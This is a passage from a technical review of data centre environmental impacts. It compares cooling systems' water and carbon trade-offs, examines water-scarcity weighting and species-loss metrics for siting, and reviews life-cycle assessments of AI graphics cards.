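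Dry cooling uses less water in total than evaporative cooling here because the power plants that respond to the added demand consume relatively little. For each kilowatt-hour of computing, dry cooling avoids about 3.6 litres on site but needs another 0.56 kWh from the grid. The responding plants consume about 1.45 litres per kilowatt-hour, so the extra electricity adds only 0.8 litres. Evaporative cooling would use less water only if those plants consumed more than about 6.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. No thermal technology in the model averages more than 3.2, so the result would reverse only on a grid that relied heavily on hydropower, and only if the analyst attributed reservoir evaporation to the electricity.

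The model does not calculate carbon emissions, but Attenni's carbon factors give a rough idea. The dry system needs 0.98 TWh more electricity a year than the evaporative one and saves 6.24 million cubic metres on site. What happens to carbon depends on which plants supply the extra power:

| Source of the extra 0.98 TWh | Added carbon (tonnes) | Added water at power plants (million m³) | Net water saved (million m³) |
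|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 11,000 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Nuclear | 12,000 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Gas | 480,000 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Coal | 804,000 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Hydropower, charged 17 L/kWh | 24,000 | 16.7 | −10.4 |

Dry cooling raises carbon emissions substantially when fossil plants supply the extra electricity. In Michigan, gas plants follow demand and coal costs more to run, so the true figure probably lies between the gas and coal rows. This shifts the burden from water to carbon, and an average emission factor can hide the shift on a grid that is mostly nuclear and hydropower.

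Evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when public water systems in many American communities have no spare capacity (Wierman and Ren, 2026, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*). That can force operators to use dry cooling, which adds to electricity demand at the summer peak, when a grid is most likely to turn to its more expensive plants, such as coal plants in Michigan.

In the Michigan model, the indirect water consumed per kilowatt-hour varies by about 50% between months even when a data centre's load is constant, and it is much higher in July than in June. The variation arises from changes in the availability of wind and solar power and in other users' electricity demand, which together determine which plants respond to the data centre's load.

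### Cooling systems that avoid the trade-off

On suitable days, the hybrid system brings in filtered outside air and turns the chiller off. It uses 10% less electricity and 34% less water than the water-cooled chiller, so choosing it over evaporative cooling shifts no burden between electricity and water. Compared with dry cooling, it consumes 17% more water but uses about a third less electricity.

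The system's savings are probably understated. Alston and colleagues let it use outside air only on days when the average temperature was at most 27°C and the average humidity at most 70%. Michigan's cold air is often humid, so only 25% of days in the year, and 3% of days in December, met both conditions. Real buildings can mix cold, humid air with warm air from the servers, so they could run without a chiller for many more hours in winter.

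If servers accept liquid at 45°C, as some new AI systems do, a dry cooler can supply it whenever the outdoor air is below about 40°C, allowing for a 5-degree gap between air and liquid. Most climates are that cool for most hours, so these systems need neither a compressor nor a cooling tower for most of the year. Masanet expects such designs to shrink the trade-off between energy and water in many locations.

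The Michigan comparison may also exaggerate the trade-off for a new building. Its electricity totals imply a PUE of about 1.8 for the evaporative system and 2.3 for the dry one. Alston and colleagues deliberately chose the worst values in the Department of Energy's range for midsize data centres, but 2.3 is well above 1.75, the highest national average for 2030 that Masanet found in studies of the United States. Masanet recommends taking PUE and WUE from the same conditions. The worst PUE and the worst WUE may come from different climates, and neither climate is likely to be Michigan's.

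### Depletion in basins without a data centre

Alston and colleagues compare the added water with local supply by calculating depletion, the share of a subbasin's water supply that people and industry consume, for each month and each subbasin. The supply is the water already consumed plus the water still available:

- depletion before = consumption ÷ supply
- depletion after = (consumption + added direct water + added indirect water) ÷ supply

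The calculation includes only the change in power plants' water consumption, since the US Geological Survey baseline already covers their previous consumption.

Alston and colleagues modelled three data centres proposed for south-east Michigan to see where depletion would rise. The centres have maximum demands of 2,700, 1,400 and 525 MW. Together they would use about 36 TWh a year and consume 124 million cubic metres of water, 43% of it at power plants. Nobody has published their cooling designs, so the team assumed liquid-cooled servers with evaporative chillers that can switch off when the weather allows.

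Subbasin 04050002 contains none of the three new data centres. Its baseline depletion is 4.4%, so users consume 44 of every 1,000 litres of supply. When power plants there raise their output for the data centres, they consume another 14.8 litres. Depletion rises to (44 + 0 + 14.8) ÷ 1,000, or 5.9%, an increase of 1.48 percentage points. Data centres elsewhere have therefore raised the subbasin's water consumption by about a third.

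Most of the rise comes in July, August and September. In those months, river flows are low, electricity demand is at its peak, and the plants that meet the added demand use more water per kilowatt-hour, so the annual figure understates depletion in late summer.

Even so, 94% of the subbasin's annual supply would remain unconsumed, so the example shows the mechanism but does not imply a shortage. The river may also lose less water than the model calculates, because the model assigns each plant's water consumption to the subbasin where the plant stands. Many of Michigan's large thermal plants are on the Great Lakes and cool their condensers with lake water. Alston and colleagues acknowledge that assigning consumption by plant location may misplace it in this way.

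Depletion rises most in the two subbasins that host the data centres, by 6.74 and 2.58 points, almost entirely because of on-site cooling. The other six of the eight most affected subbasins host no data centre. In the four most affected of those six, depletion rises by between 0.81 and 1.5 points.

Moving the same three loads to sites in western, central and south-eastern Michigan lowers the largest increase in any subbasin from 6.74 to 2.78 points. Total water consumption stays almost exactly the same. Spreading data centres out can therefore protect the worst-hit basin, but it also brings new consumption to basins that had none, some of which may already be short of water. (Studies that weight water by scarcity try to put a number on that difference.)

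### Ceres and the range of US estimates

The Michigan model covers one state, while *Water Behind the Watts* (August 2026), by the US sustainability nonprofit Ceres, covers seven: Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona. These states host about half of the country's data centres. Ceres estimates that the data centres in these states depend on 3.4 trillion gallons (12.9 trillion litres) of fresh water a year for their electricity. Plants that use water generate 78% of the power in the seven states. According to Maven's Notebook's *CERES REPORT* (2026), Ceres also found that 66% of those plants face medium-high to extremely high water stress.

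Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* makes clear that the 12.9 trillion litres are withdrawals, and most of that water returns to its source. US data centres used about 192 TWh in 2024. If the seven states account for half of that, the total is 134 litres per kilowatt-hour. Masanet gives a range of 0 to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour for withdrawals at thermal plants, but less than 5 for consumption. Comparing the Ceres figure with the Michigan model's 1.45 litres would make the seven states' water use per kilowatt-hour look almost a hundred times higher.

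California has the highest total, almost 1.4 trillion gallons (5.3 trillion litres). Facilities Dive, a trade publication, links this to hydropower and reservoir evaporation, but evaporation cannot be the main cause. Large US reservoirs lose an average of 26 litres to evaporation per kilowatt-hour, so even if California's data centres alone had used all 192 TWh and bought only hydropower, they would have accounted for only 5.0 trillion litres.

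Most of the total is probably water that passes through turbines and flows downstream. A dam with a drop of 100 metres needs about 4,000 litres to generate one kilowatt-hour. According to *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* (Boudreau, 2026), only 194 of the more than 1,400 plants in the analysis reported their water use, and Ceres used factors from the World Resources Institute for the rest. Masanet notes that the institute's guidance counts turbine flow as withdrawal. California's first place is therefore weak evidence that siting a data centre there leaves less water for others.

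The Ceres analysis is more useful for showing where the plants are. If two-thirds of the water-using plants are in water-stressed areas, there is a good chance that at least one of them would help meet added demand. But the analysis assigns data centres a share of each state's generation, although power crosses state lines, and it does not identify which plants would increase output to meet a new load.

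Masanet reviewed 31 large-scale estimates of data centre water use, including the Ceres estimate, against 14 best practices. These practices include stating whether a figure means withdrawal or consumption, explaining how evaporation from hydropower is counted, and using factors that match the place and period. Ceres received the top mark for defining its terms, but the lowest for using them consistently and for explaining how it treats hydropower.

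Among the studies covered earlier, Xiao and colleagues' study gets the top mark on 16 of the 21 items that apply to it, but the lowest on hydropower. Aczel and colleagues' study gets the lowest mark on 18 of 22, which is another reason to treat its water totals as rough. Overall, 85% of the studies that estimate indirect water use do not explain how they treat hydropower.

To show the effect of these choices, Masanet combined the extreme assumptions in published US studies into two estimates of water use for 2030, which differ by a factor of about 24. Forecasts of server electricity, 295 and 612 TWh, account for only a factor of two. The rest comes from the water assigned to each kilowatt-hour of computing, 1.4 litres in the low case and 15.8 in the high case. The low case leaves out hydropower. The high case uses a grid factor based on data from 1995 to 2000, before gas and wind replaced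 much of the country's coal power.

### Fixed plants and simplified grids

A dispatch model avoids the errors of an average factor, but its accuracy depends on how well it represents the grid. The Michigan model reduces the state to four regions joined by four lines, each with a limit of 6,000 MW. Alston and colleagues chose that limit to keep congestion from dominating the results. That choice largely explains why moving the three data centres hardly changed indirect water use. On a real network, a congested line can force a nearby plant to respond, so location may matter more than the model suggests.

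The cost table also casts doubt on which basins lose water. Every gas plant has the same cost, so the software has no economic basis for choosing one over another unless a line limit restricts the choice. When the state needs only some of its gas plants, the choice among them is essentially arbitrary, and so is the subbasin where the added water consumption occurs in the model. Costs for individual plants would fix this. Without them, the statewide volume of indirect water is more reliable than its distribution among subbasins.

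The model also includes only plants inside Michigan, although the state trades power with its neighbours. It assumes that thermal plants are always available at full capacity. It uses electricity demand from 2023 and water data from 2019, an exceptionally wet year in Michigan. The same added consumption would cause more depletion in a dry year.

The greatest simplification is the assumption that utilities build nothing new. The three proposed data centres have a combined maximum demand equal to a seventh of the state's installed capacity, and utilities are unlikely to meet that for decades with only their existing plants. They might build gas plants, wind farms or batteries, or keep an old coal plant open. In Johnson and colleagues' model, new construction lowered the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour of added load. Indirect water use per kilowatt-hour could fall to almost nothing with new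 wind farms or rise with a new nuclear plant.

ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, objects that a leading national estimate of data centres' indirect water use leaves out on-site power and power purchase agreements, which may include more wind and solar than the grid does. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft all report that their electricity is 100% renewable. But a contract with an existing wind farm does not change which plants increase output to meet the servers' demand. A contract lowers water use and carbon only if it leads to a wind farm that would not otherwise have been built, and the Michigan model cannot capture this effect because it holds the set of plants fixed.

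## Studies that weight water by scarcity or convert impacts into species loss

The Michigan model gives a depletion figure for every subbasin, which is useful to a local water manager but makes it awkward to compare Michigan with Montana. The studies in this section reduce each site to one number. Some multiply water use by a local scarcity factor, and others convert water use, carbon emissions and air pollution into an estimate of species lost. This makes sites easy to rank, but the ranking can depend heavily on how the number is calculated.

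### How a scarcity factor is built

The consensus factors in LCA come from AWARE (Available Water Remaining), which an international working group published in 2018. AWARE estimates how likely it is that consuming water in one place deprives another user, whether human or ecosystem. For each basin and month, it takes the water supply, subtracts what people consume and what river life needs, and divides the remainder by the basin's area. The factor compares that remainder with the world average, which is 13.6 litres per square metre per month:

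factor = world average remaining ÷ local remaining

A basin with a tenth of the world average left gets a factor of 10. Two invented basins show what this does to a comparison between sites:

| | Wet basin | Dry basin |
|---|---|---|
| Supply (litres per m² per month) | 50 | 3 |
| Consumed by people | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Needed by rivers | 20 | 1.4 |
| Remaining | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| Scarcity factor | 0.5 | 20 |
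| Data centre's consumption (million litres a year) | 600 | 100 |
| Weighted consumption (million litres a year) | 300 | 2,000 |

The data centre in the dry basin uses a sixth as much water, but its weighted impact is nearly seven times as large.

Many earlier methods divided water use by supply, which doesn't show how much water is left. A basin where people use half the water may have ten cubic metres left or a million. In the example, people consume 5.6% of the supply in the wet basin and 31% in the dry one. Multiplying each site's litres by those ratios gives about 34 million weighted litres for the wet site and 31 million for the dry one, so the wet site now looks slightly worse.

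AWARE limits its factors to between 0.1 and 100. A basin gets 100 if water needs exceed supply, or if it has less than a hundredth of the world average left. Those cases account for 38% of the water people consume worldwide, and among them a slightly overdrawn river gets the same factor as a badly overdrawn one. The working group set these limits by judgement, rejecting a wider range because location would then have outweighed any gain from using water more efficiently.

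The estimate of how much water rivers need is the most uncertain input. AWARE reserves 30–60% of natural flow, depending on the season, to keep rivers in "fair" condition. If it reserved 80% all year, the share of world water consumption in basins that are overdrawn for at least one month would rise from 33% to 50%.

The scarcity factors also change as data improve. In *The updated and improved method for water scarcity impact assessment in LCA*, Seitfudem, Berger and colleagues (2025) used newer supply and consumption data to recalculate them for 9,406 basins. The factors changed by more than 10% for over half of the world's water consumption, and in some types of basin they changed a hundredfold. A small difference in scarcity-weighted water consumption between two sites is therefore a weak reason to choose one over the other.

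AWARE also assumes that each user is small relative to the basin. That is doubtful for a very large data centre, whose own consumption can make the basin's water scarcer. A depletion calculation like Michigan's suits such cases better.

### How much the year 2080 should count

Data centres can operate for decades, during which their rivers may become more or less stressed. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, built a method called SCARF that includes projected stress:

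- weighted impact = (direct water + indirect water) × stress factor
- stress factor = weighted average of the basin's water stress in 2019, 2030, 2050 and 2080

Water stress here is the ratio of demand to supply, from the World Resources Institute's Aqueduct data. The weight on each date shrinks with a discount rate, r, in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 + r)^(years after 2019). Wu and colleagues use 3%, following a 1974 US water law, and also test 1.4%, a rate that gives more weight to future generations, and 7%, a common rate in US federal budgeting. The formula gives these weights:

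| Discount rate | 2019 | 2030 | 2050 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 34% | 29% | 22% | 15% |
| 3% | 44% | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| 7% | 62% | 29% | 8% | 1% |

Wu and colleagues applied SCARF to Google's US data centres because Google publishes water consumption for each site. At a 3% rate, the sites in medium-stress regions had more than twice the weighted impact of those in high-stress regions. Sites in Georgia and the Carolinas, for example, scored worse than sites in Texas and Nevada because they consumed much more water.

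A Nevada site had a smaller weighted impact than a Virginia site at low discount rates but a larger one at high rates. A hypothetical pair of sites shows how this can happen. A desert site consumes 220 million litres a year in a basin whose stress stays at 0.5, so its weighted impact is 110 million at any rate. An eastern site consumes 1,000 million litres a year in a basin whose stress rises from 0.10 in 2019 to 0.11, 0.13 and finally 0.17. Its weighted impact is 120 million at 1.4%, 113 million at 3% and 106 million at 7%, so the desert site is better at the two lower rates and worse at 7%.

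A discount rate can reverse the ranking of two sites only if water stress in their basins changes at different speeds and their scores are close enough for the difference to matter. Reversals therefore depend on the projections for 2050 and 2080 as much as on ethics. SCARF's choice of dates also affects the result. With no discounting, its four dates would count equally, although 2080 is thirty years after the previous date and 2030 only eleven.

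The Google ranking has two other weaknesses. Google does not publish electricity use by site, so Wu and colleagues used the capacity of the largest data centre within 100 miles as a proxy. This could greatly overstate the electricity use of a small site near a very large one, and therefore its indirect water use. SCARF also multiplies indirect water use by the water stress in the data centre's own basin, although the power plants that use this water may be in other basins.

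Water stress also changes within the year. In a separate test on requests to language models, Wu and colleagues found that serving a request in Arizona had a lower weighted impact than in Wyoming from January to March, but more than twice Wyoming's impact in the dry months from April to June. An annual average would hide this reversal. An operator that could move requests between the two states would have a reason to send them to Wyoming in spring.

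### Scarcity at the power plants

*Balancing Bits and Drops* avoids SCARF's error by applying separate factors to direct and indirect water. It uses AWARE-US, a version of AWARE with monthly factors for every US county, measured against a US average. Nearly 75% of its 4,147 data centre locations have elevated water stress in at least one month a year. About 30% reach the maximum factor of 100 in at least one month, and 12% are under stress all year.

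Those figures describe only the water around the data centres. For indirect water, the analysis divides the US grid into 27 regions and, for each, averages the scarcity factors of the counties with water-using power plants. For data centres in Dallas, Las Vegas, Columbus, Tulsa and Boardman, Oregon, water is substantially scarcer around their regions' power plants than around the data centres, so a local water permit would miss much of the harm.

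The average scarcity factor weights each plant by its electricity output, not its water consumption, which can distort the result. Suppose two plants generate the same amount of electricity. One uses dry cooling in a county with a factor of 50 and consumes 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. The other consumes 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour in a county with a factor of 0.5. Multiplying the output-weighted factor of about 25 by the average consumption of 1 litre gives about 25 weighted litres per kilowatt-hour. Multiplying each plant's consumption by its own county's factor before averaging gives about 5. If plants in dry counties tend to use less water, as their operators have good reason to ensure, the method overstates off-site harm.

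The analysis is careful about volumes, however, using reported plant data to estimate water intensity by fuel in each region. For gas, this ranges from 0.69 to 3.23 litres per kilowatt-hour among regions with any consumption, so a single national figure of 0.80 would understate the highest regional value by 75%.

The analysis simulated 10-megawatt data centres in the five largest US markets, with a load that followed Google search traffic, to test whether saving litres also reduces harm. A scheduler that could move work between markets to minimise litres often saved some water but raised scarcity-weighted water use, because it chose places with low cooling needs whose power plants were in stressed basins. A rule that minimised carbon and weighted water together cut each by up to 25%. The scheduler was given all future conditions in advance, so a real one would achieve smaller cuts.

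Scarcity weighting can also turn a water saving from dry cooling into an increase. In the Michigan comparison, dry cooling saved about 4.4 litres on site for every litre it added at power plants, so it lowers scarcity-weighted water use unless water is more than about 4.4 times as scarce at the plants as at the site. *Balancing Bits and Drops* found that when dry cooling raised PUE from 1.2 to 1.5, total water use fell in many US markets, but scarcity-weighted use rose in some of those markets.

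### From grams and litres to species

Scarcity weighting makes litres from different basins comparable, but it does not show whether saving a litre is worth emitting an extra gram of carbon dioxide. Shi and Ding's BIRDS framework converts both water use and carbon emissions into species-years, using factors from ReCiPe 2016, an established life-cycle assessment method. *When Servers Meet Species* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, explains that damage of 0.0001 species-years means an expected loss of a ten-thousandth of a species in one region within one year.

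At the default horizon of 100 years, a kilogram of CO2 equivalent causes 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ species-years of damage and a cubic metre of water 1.35 × 10⁻⁸. A kilogram of acidifying pollution, measured as sulphur dioxide, causes 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, and a kilogram of ozone-forming pollution, measured as nitrogen oxides, causes 1.29 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying each by the amount a grid releases or consumes per kilowatt-hour, and adding the results, gives:

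| Grid | Species-years per kWh | Lowest of the four on |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.52 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Species loss |
| Norway | 3.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Carbon, acidification, ozone formation |
| United Kingdom | 5.34 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Water |
| California | 6.63 × 10⁻¹⁰ | None of these |

The species-loss figures per kilowatt-hour are tiny because a kilowatt-hour is a small amount of energy. Shi and Ding estimate that serving 100 trillion tokens a day, roughly the traffic Google reported in May 2026, causes about 0.85 species-years of damage a year. They describe their results as comparative estimates, not exact measurements of damage.

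They also checked whether annual averages hide hourly changes. In a sample of one day from each quarter of 2024, France had the lowest species loss and the United Kingdom the lowest water use in all 96 hours. Norway had the lowest carbon in 51% of the hours and France in the rest. The two grids are nearly tied on carbon, so an operator that chose France over Norway would emit little more.

That sample also overstates how often carbon and species loss favour different grids. Across the 256 combinations of days that Shi and Ding tried, the two indicators disagreed in a median of 17.7% of hours and a maximum of 63.5%. In 24 combinations, they agreed in every hour. Water and species loss disagree much more persistently.

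### Why France wins only at 100 years

The time horizon is the number of years of future damage that the conversion factors include. A tonne of carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, so its factor grows with the horizon, while the factors for acidification and ozone formation stay the same. With average US electricity, warming makes up 71% of the damage over 20 years, 89% over 100 and 99% over 1,000. Over 20 years, acidification and ozone formation make up nearly all the rest.

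Dividing one conversion factor by another gives the implied exchange rate between impacts:

| Horizon | One litre of water counts as | One gram of SO2 equivalent counts as | Best grid on annual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.001 g CO2e | 398 g CO2e | Norway |
| 100 years | 4.8 g CO2e | 76 g CO2e | France |
| 1,000 years | 0.5 g CO2e | 8 g CO2e | Norway |

Water counts for almost nothing over a 20-year horizon, most over 100 years and little over 1,000 years. Water use is Norway's only disadvantage, so Norway ranks below France only at the 100-year horizon.

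The water factor is about 22,000 times smaller at 20 years than at 100, probably because ReCiPe's short-horizon set leaves out the damage that water consumption does to ecosystems on land, rather than because of the shorter period itself. Each ReCiPe time horizon also includes judgements about which kinds of damage are certain enough to count. Someone who picks 20 years because near-term damage seems more urgent therefore also gives water almost no weight, perhaps without noticing.

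The job scheduler with equal weights treated a litre of water as equal to 28 or 59 grams of CO2 equivalent, depending on the candidate regions. That is roughly six to twelve times the value BIRDS gives even at 100 years, so a move to a hydropower region that scores badly in the scheduler may look good when measured in species-years.

### What the species count leaves out

France's lead over Norway at 100 years is fragile. It is 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ species-years per kilowatt-hour, equal to the damage from 7.8 litres of water in BIRDS. The two grids would tie if net evaporation from Norwegian reservoirs were about 8 litres per kilowatt-hour lower than the figure in BIRDS and France's figure stayed the same. In Lampert and colleagues' estimates for Washington state, subtracting the water the land would have lost without the lake cut the lake's evaporation by more than three-quarters. A similar correction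 to the 17 litres in Attenni's table would remove about 13, more than enough to put Norway ahead of France.

BIRDS also uses a single water factor for all countries, so a litre lost from a Norwegian reservoir is assigned the same damage as one taken from a Californian river. GreenDirector's scarcity weighting moved the Nordic zones from the highest water use in Europe to almost the lowest, and a local factor in BIRDS would probably lower Norway's estimated water damage too.

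BIRDS does not include land occupation among its nine kinds of impact, which are warming, water consumption, acidification, ozone formation, toxicity on land, in fresh water and in the sea, and nutrient pollution of fresh water and the sea. A hydropower reservoir that floods a valley or a wind farm on a moor therefore affects a grid's score only through its emissions and water consumption.

This omission matters most for Norway, where hydropower and onshore wind generate 98% of the electricity. Gilad et al. (2024) assessed that system's effects on wildlife and found that hydropower does the most harm to species richness, the number of species living in an area. Power lines mostly affect mammals, by converting habitat and breaking it up. Most of the generation is in the west, centre and north, so a data centre near Oslo, in the south-east, would use low-carbon electricity whose effects on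 wildlife fall largely elsewhere.

Adding land use would raise Norway's score and probably barely change France's, since nuclear plants occupy little land. Correcting the water figures would lower Norway's score. Nobody has made both changes in one calculation, so BIRDS does not establish which grid is better for wildlife, though it does show that the lowest-carbon grid need not be the best.

Toxicity and nutrient pollution account for less than 0.01% of the damage. For grid electricity, Shi and Ding rely on inventories of air pollutants, which contain little about waste from mining uranium, copper or coal. The near-zero share therefore probably reflects missing data more than an absence of harm.

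### Four indicators and four best locations

Shi, Shen and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Energy*, use their PRISM framework to compare 46 cloud locations around the world on energy, carbon, scarcity-weighted water and species loss. In a sample of six of these locations, Melbourne had the lowest energy use, Los Angeles the lowest carbon, Kuala Lumpur the lowest weighted water and Frankfurt the lowest species loss.

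In this comparison, energy use differs between locations only through PUE, and Melbourne has the lowest. Compared with the best location on each indicator, however, Melbourne has 194% higher carbon emissions, 195% more species loss and 4,637% higher weighted water use. Choosing the best location for carbon, water or species loss instead would raise energy use by at most 8.4%.

Indicators conflict almost entirely because of differences between locations. Within one data centre, the carbon, water and species impacts per kilowatt-hour are the same for every model and chip, so the combination that uses the least energy also has the lowest operating impact on every indicator. When Shi and colleagues added the impact of making the hardware, the best set-up differed between indicators in only 4 of 882 cases.

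Frankfurt's first place on species loss is surprising, because warming dominates the damage on most grids and Los Angeles had the lowest carbon of the six. The likely reason is that PRISM multiplies water used on site by the local scarcity factor before converting it to species loss, but uses one conversion factor everywhere for water consumed in generating electricity. With the 100-year factors from BIRDS, a litre evaporated by a cooling tower in a basin with a scarcity factor of 50 counts as about 240 grams of CO2 equivalent, while a litre evaporated from a hydropower reservoir in the same basin counts as 4.8 grams.

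How PRISM weights water is also not entirely clear. Its summary formula multiplies both direct and indirect water by the data centre's own scarcity factor, as SCARF does, but according to its appendix, each flow takes the factor of the place where it occurs.

To choose among locations, PRISM calculates a penalty for each indicator, which is the percentage by which a plan exceeds the best achievable value. It then selects the plan whose largest penalty is smallest. Shi and colleagues tested this by routing a day of real language model requests among 12 regions, with invented limits on each region's capacity. The median results for the worst penalty were:

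| Routing rule | Worst penalty |
|---|---|
| Spread the load, ignoring the environment | 597% |
| Minimise energy only | 568% |
| Minimise weighted water only | 186% |
| WaterWise, which combines carbon and water | 158% |
| PRISM | 75% |

PRISM's plan was 75% above the best achievable value on both carbon and water. WaterWise was only 23% above on carbon, so PRISM gave up carbon savings to avoid a large water penalty. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the extra water use would do, which these percentages don't measure.

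PRISM has the advantage of not requiring anyone to state how many grams of carbon a litre of water is worth, but the list of candidate locations determines that exchange rate instead. Kuala Lumpur's weighted water is about a forty-seventh of Melbourne's, so any other location scores very badly on water by comparison, even one that uses a modest amount in a basin with plenty. If Kuala Lumpur had no servers available, every other location's water penalty would shrink and PRISM would give carbon more weight, even though water conditions had not changed anywhere.

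## Life cycle assessments of servers and cooling systems

The studies covered so far mostly cover only the impacts of operating a data centre. Life cycle assessments also include mining, chip making, construction and disposal, in up to 16 impact categories. Siting a data centre on a different grid changes the impacts of its electricity but not those of mining copper or making chips, because the same mines and factories supply servers to every site.

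### What a dismantled graphics card revealed

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, assessed Nvidia's A100, the GPU developers used most to train AI from 2020 to late 2023. Their system boundary runs from mining to disposal but includes only the GPU card, not the rest of the server, the network, the cooling or the building. They assume the card runs continuously at 400 watts for three years.

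Cloud companies supplied broken cards for the study. The team separated one into its casing, heatsink, circuit board, power regulators and main chip with memory. They ground most of the parts to powder, heated the powder to destroy the plastics, dissolved the metals in acid and measured the elements in the solution. They used the results to correct the metal quantities from commercial databases, but still relied on those databases for data on factory processes.

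Making the card emits about 128 kg of CO2 equivalent. The main chip and its memory account for 82% of that, because chip factories use a lot of energy. The heatsink, which is 98% copper, accounts for only 4% of the carbon but 91% of the cancer-related toxicity and 80% of the depletion of minerals and metals. Measuring the card's actual materials instead of relying on generic data raised the carbon estimate by less than 2% and the estimate of mineral and metal depletion by 33%, so generic data seem adequate for carbon but much less so for metals.

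Falk and colleagues then scaled their assessment of the card up to two training runs. They used 1.08 million GPU-hours in France for BLOOM, an open language model, and 57 million in Iowa for OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure comes from unofficial estimates.

| | GPT-4 in Iowa | BLOOM in France |
|---|---|---|
| Categories led by use, out of 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Use: share of climate impact | 96.8% | 86.9% |
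| Use: share of fossil resource depletion | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Manufacturing: share of cancer toxicity | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| Manufacturing: share of mineral and metal depletion | 71.2% | 85.1% |

Manufacturing also causes 81% of GPT-4's phosphorus pollution of fresh water. According to the paper's abstract, manufacturing is the largest contributor in six categories for GPT-4, but the results section lists substantial contributions in only four.

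Manufacturing can account for the largest share of an impact that is itself small. Falk and colleagues also divided each impact by one person's yearly budget, meaning their share of what the planet can sustain. Training GPT-4 used the climate budgets of 11,522 people, but the cancer-toxicity budgets of only 708 and the metal budgets of 678. For a card in Iowa, carbon is still the biggest problem on this measure. BLOOM in France used only 53 climate budgets, compared with roughly 100 for fine particles and nearly 200 for fossil resources. The fossil figure is high partly because the method counts uranium as a fossil resource.

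### The same card in three countries

BLOOM and GPT-4 differ in size as well as location, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the site. *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the French environment agency ADEME, models the same A100 GPU in France, the United States and China. The modelled card answers user requests for three years at an average of 125 watts, using 3,285 kWh.

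| Impact of one A100 | Making it | Running it in France | Running it in the US | Running it in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (kg CO2e) | 126 | 355 | 1,800 | 2,710 |
| Water (m³ equivalent) | 60 | 58 | 61 | 157 |
| Land (index) | 6 | 16 | 24 | 10 |
| Ionising radiation (kBq uranium-235 equivalent) | 554 | 4,700 | 1,510 | 391 |
| Phosphorus in fresh water (g) | 2.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Mineral and metal depletion (g antimony equivalent) | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
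| Cancer toxicity (cases per million cards) | 37 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Moving the card from the United States to France cuts its operating carbon emissions by 80% but triples ionising radiation and phosphorus pollution. Moving it from China to France cuts those emissions by 87% but multiplies radiation and phosphorus pollution by about twelve and raises land use by roughly 60%. The radiation comes largely from France's nuclear industry. Most siting studies compare carbon, water and land, and leave out radiation and phosphorus.

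Metal depletion and cancer toxicity, the last two rows, hardly change with location because making the card accounts for at least 94% of the first and 99% of the second in all three countries, leaving aside air freight and disposal. Water use is moderately sensitive to location. Manufacturing accounts for about half of it in both France and the United States, so moving between them saves almost no water. The water total omits cooling at the data centre, and it omits disposal because of a database error.

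The toxicity figures are the least certain. They are estimates of extra disease cases across the whole population, so a severe risk to one village near a smelter can look the same as a tiny risk to millions of people. Falk and colleagues also warn that databases leave out illegal dumping of electronic waste, which probably makes disposal look cleaner than it is.

Manufacturing's share of the card's climate impact also depends on how hard the card works. In France, the share is 25% in this case, at 125 watts, and 10% if the card trains models at 400 watts. The 125-watt figure comes from 14 days of measurements on one small cluster, so the share for busier services would fall between 10% and 25%.

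The table uses 108 grams per kilowatt-hour for French electricity, which is higher than some other estimates. An earlier assessment of BLOOM used 57 grams, partly because it left out grid losses and imported power. With that figure, manufacturing's share in the 125-watt case would rise to 38%.

### What a cleaner site leaves behind

*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, estimates that manufacturing an H100, the A100's successor, emits 885.5 kg of CO2 equivalent, including an eighth of the emissions from making the server that houses it. By this estimate, manufacturing a whole eight-GPU server emits 7.1 tonnes.

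If the server draws 5 kW on average for three years in a building with a PUE of 1.2, it needs 5 kW × 26,280 hours × 1.2 = 157,680 kWh. On Grid B, the accounting section's mix of gas, coal and nuclear power at 460 grams per kilowatt-hour, generating that electricity emits 72.5 tonnes. On Grid A, the mix of hydropower, nuclear and wind power at 17 grams per kilowatt-hour, it emits 2.7 tonnes.

Moving from Grid B to Grid A cuts operating emissions by 96%. When manufacturing is included, total emissions fall from 79.6 to 9.8 tonnes, a cut of 88%. Manufacturing then accounts for 73% of the remaining emissions.

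The result depends on the manufacturing figure, and published figures vary widely. Nvidia reports 1,312 kg for a baseboard with eight H100s, or 164 kg per card. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses Nvidia's figure for its own GPUs and lists the figure's partial scope as a limitation. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates 225 kg per card and notes that eight cards have about the same production impact as the rest of the server, which implies around 3.6 tonnes for the whole machine.

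| Manufacturing figure | Tonnes | Share of total on Grid B | Share of total on Grid A | Cut in total from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, cards and baseboard only | 1.3 | 2% | 33% | 95% |
| Morand and colleagues, doubled for the rest of the server | 3.6 | 5% | 57% | 92% |
| *Measured from the feed*, cards and server | 7.1 | 9% | 73% | 88% |

The choice of figure for manufacturing emissions barely affects the case for moving, but it matters much more for what an operator should do next. With the highest figure, making the server emits more than running it on any grid below about 45 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is roughly Sweden's level. With the lowest, this is true only below 8 grams, which is lower than any grid in this example.

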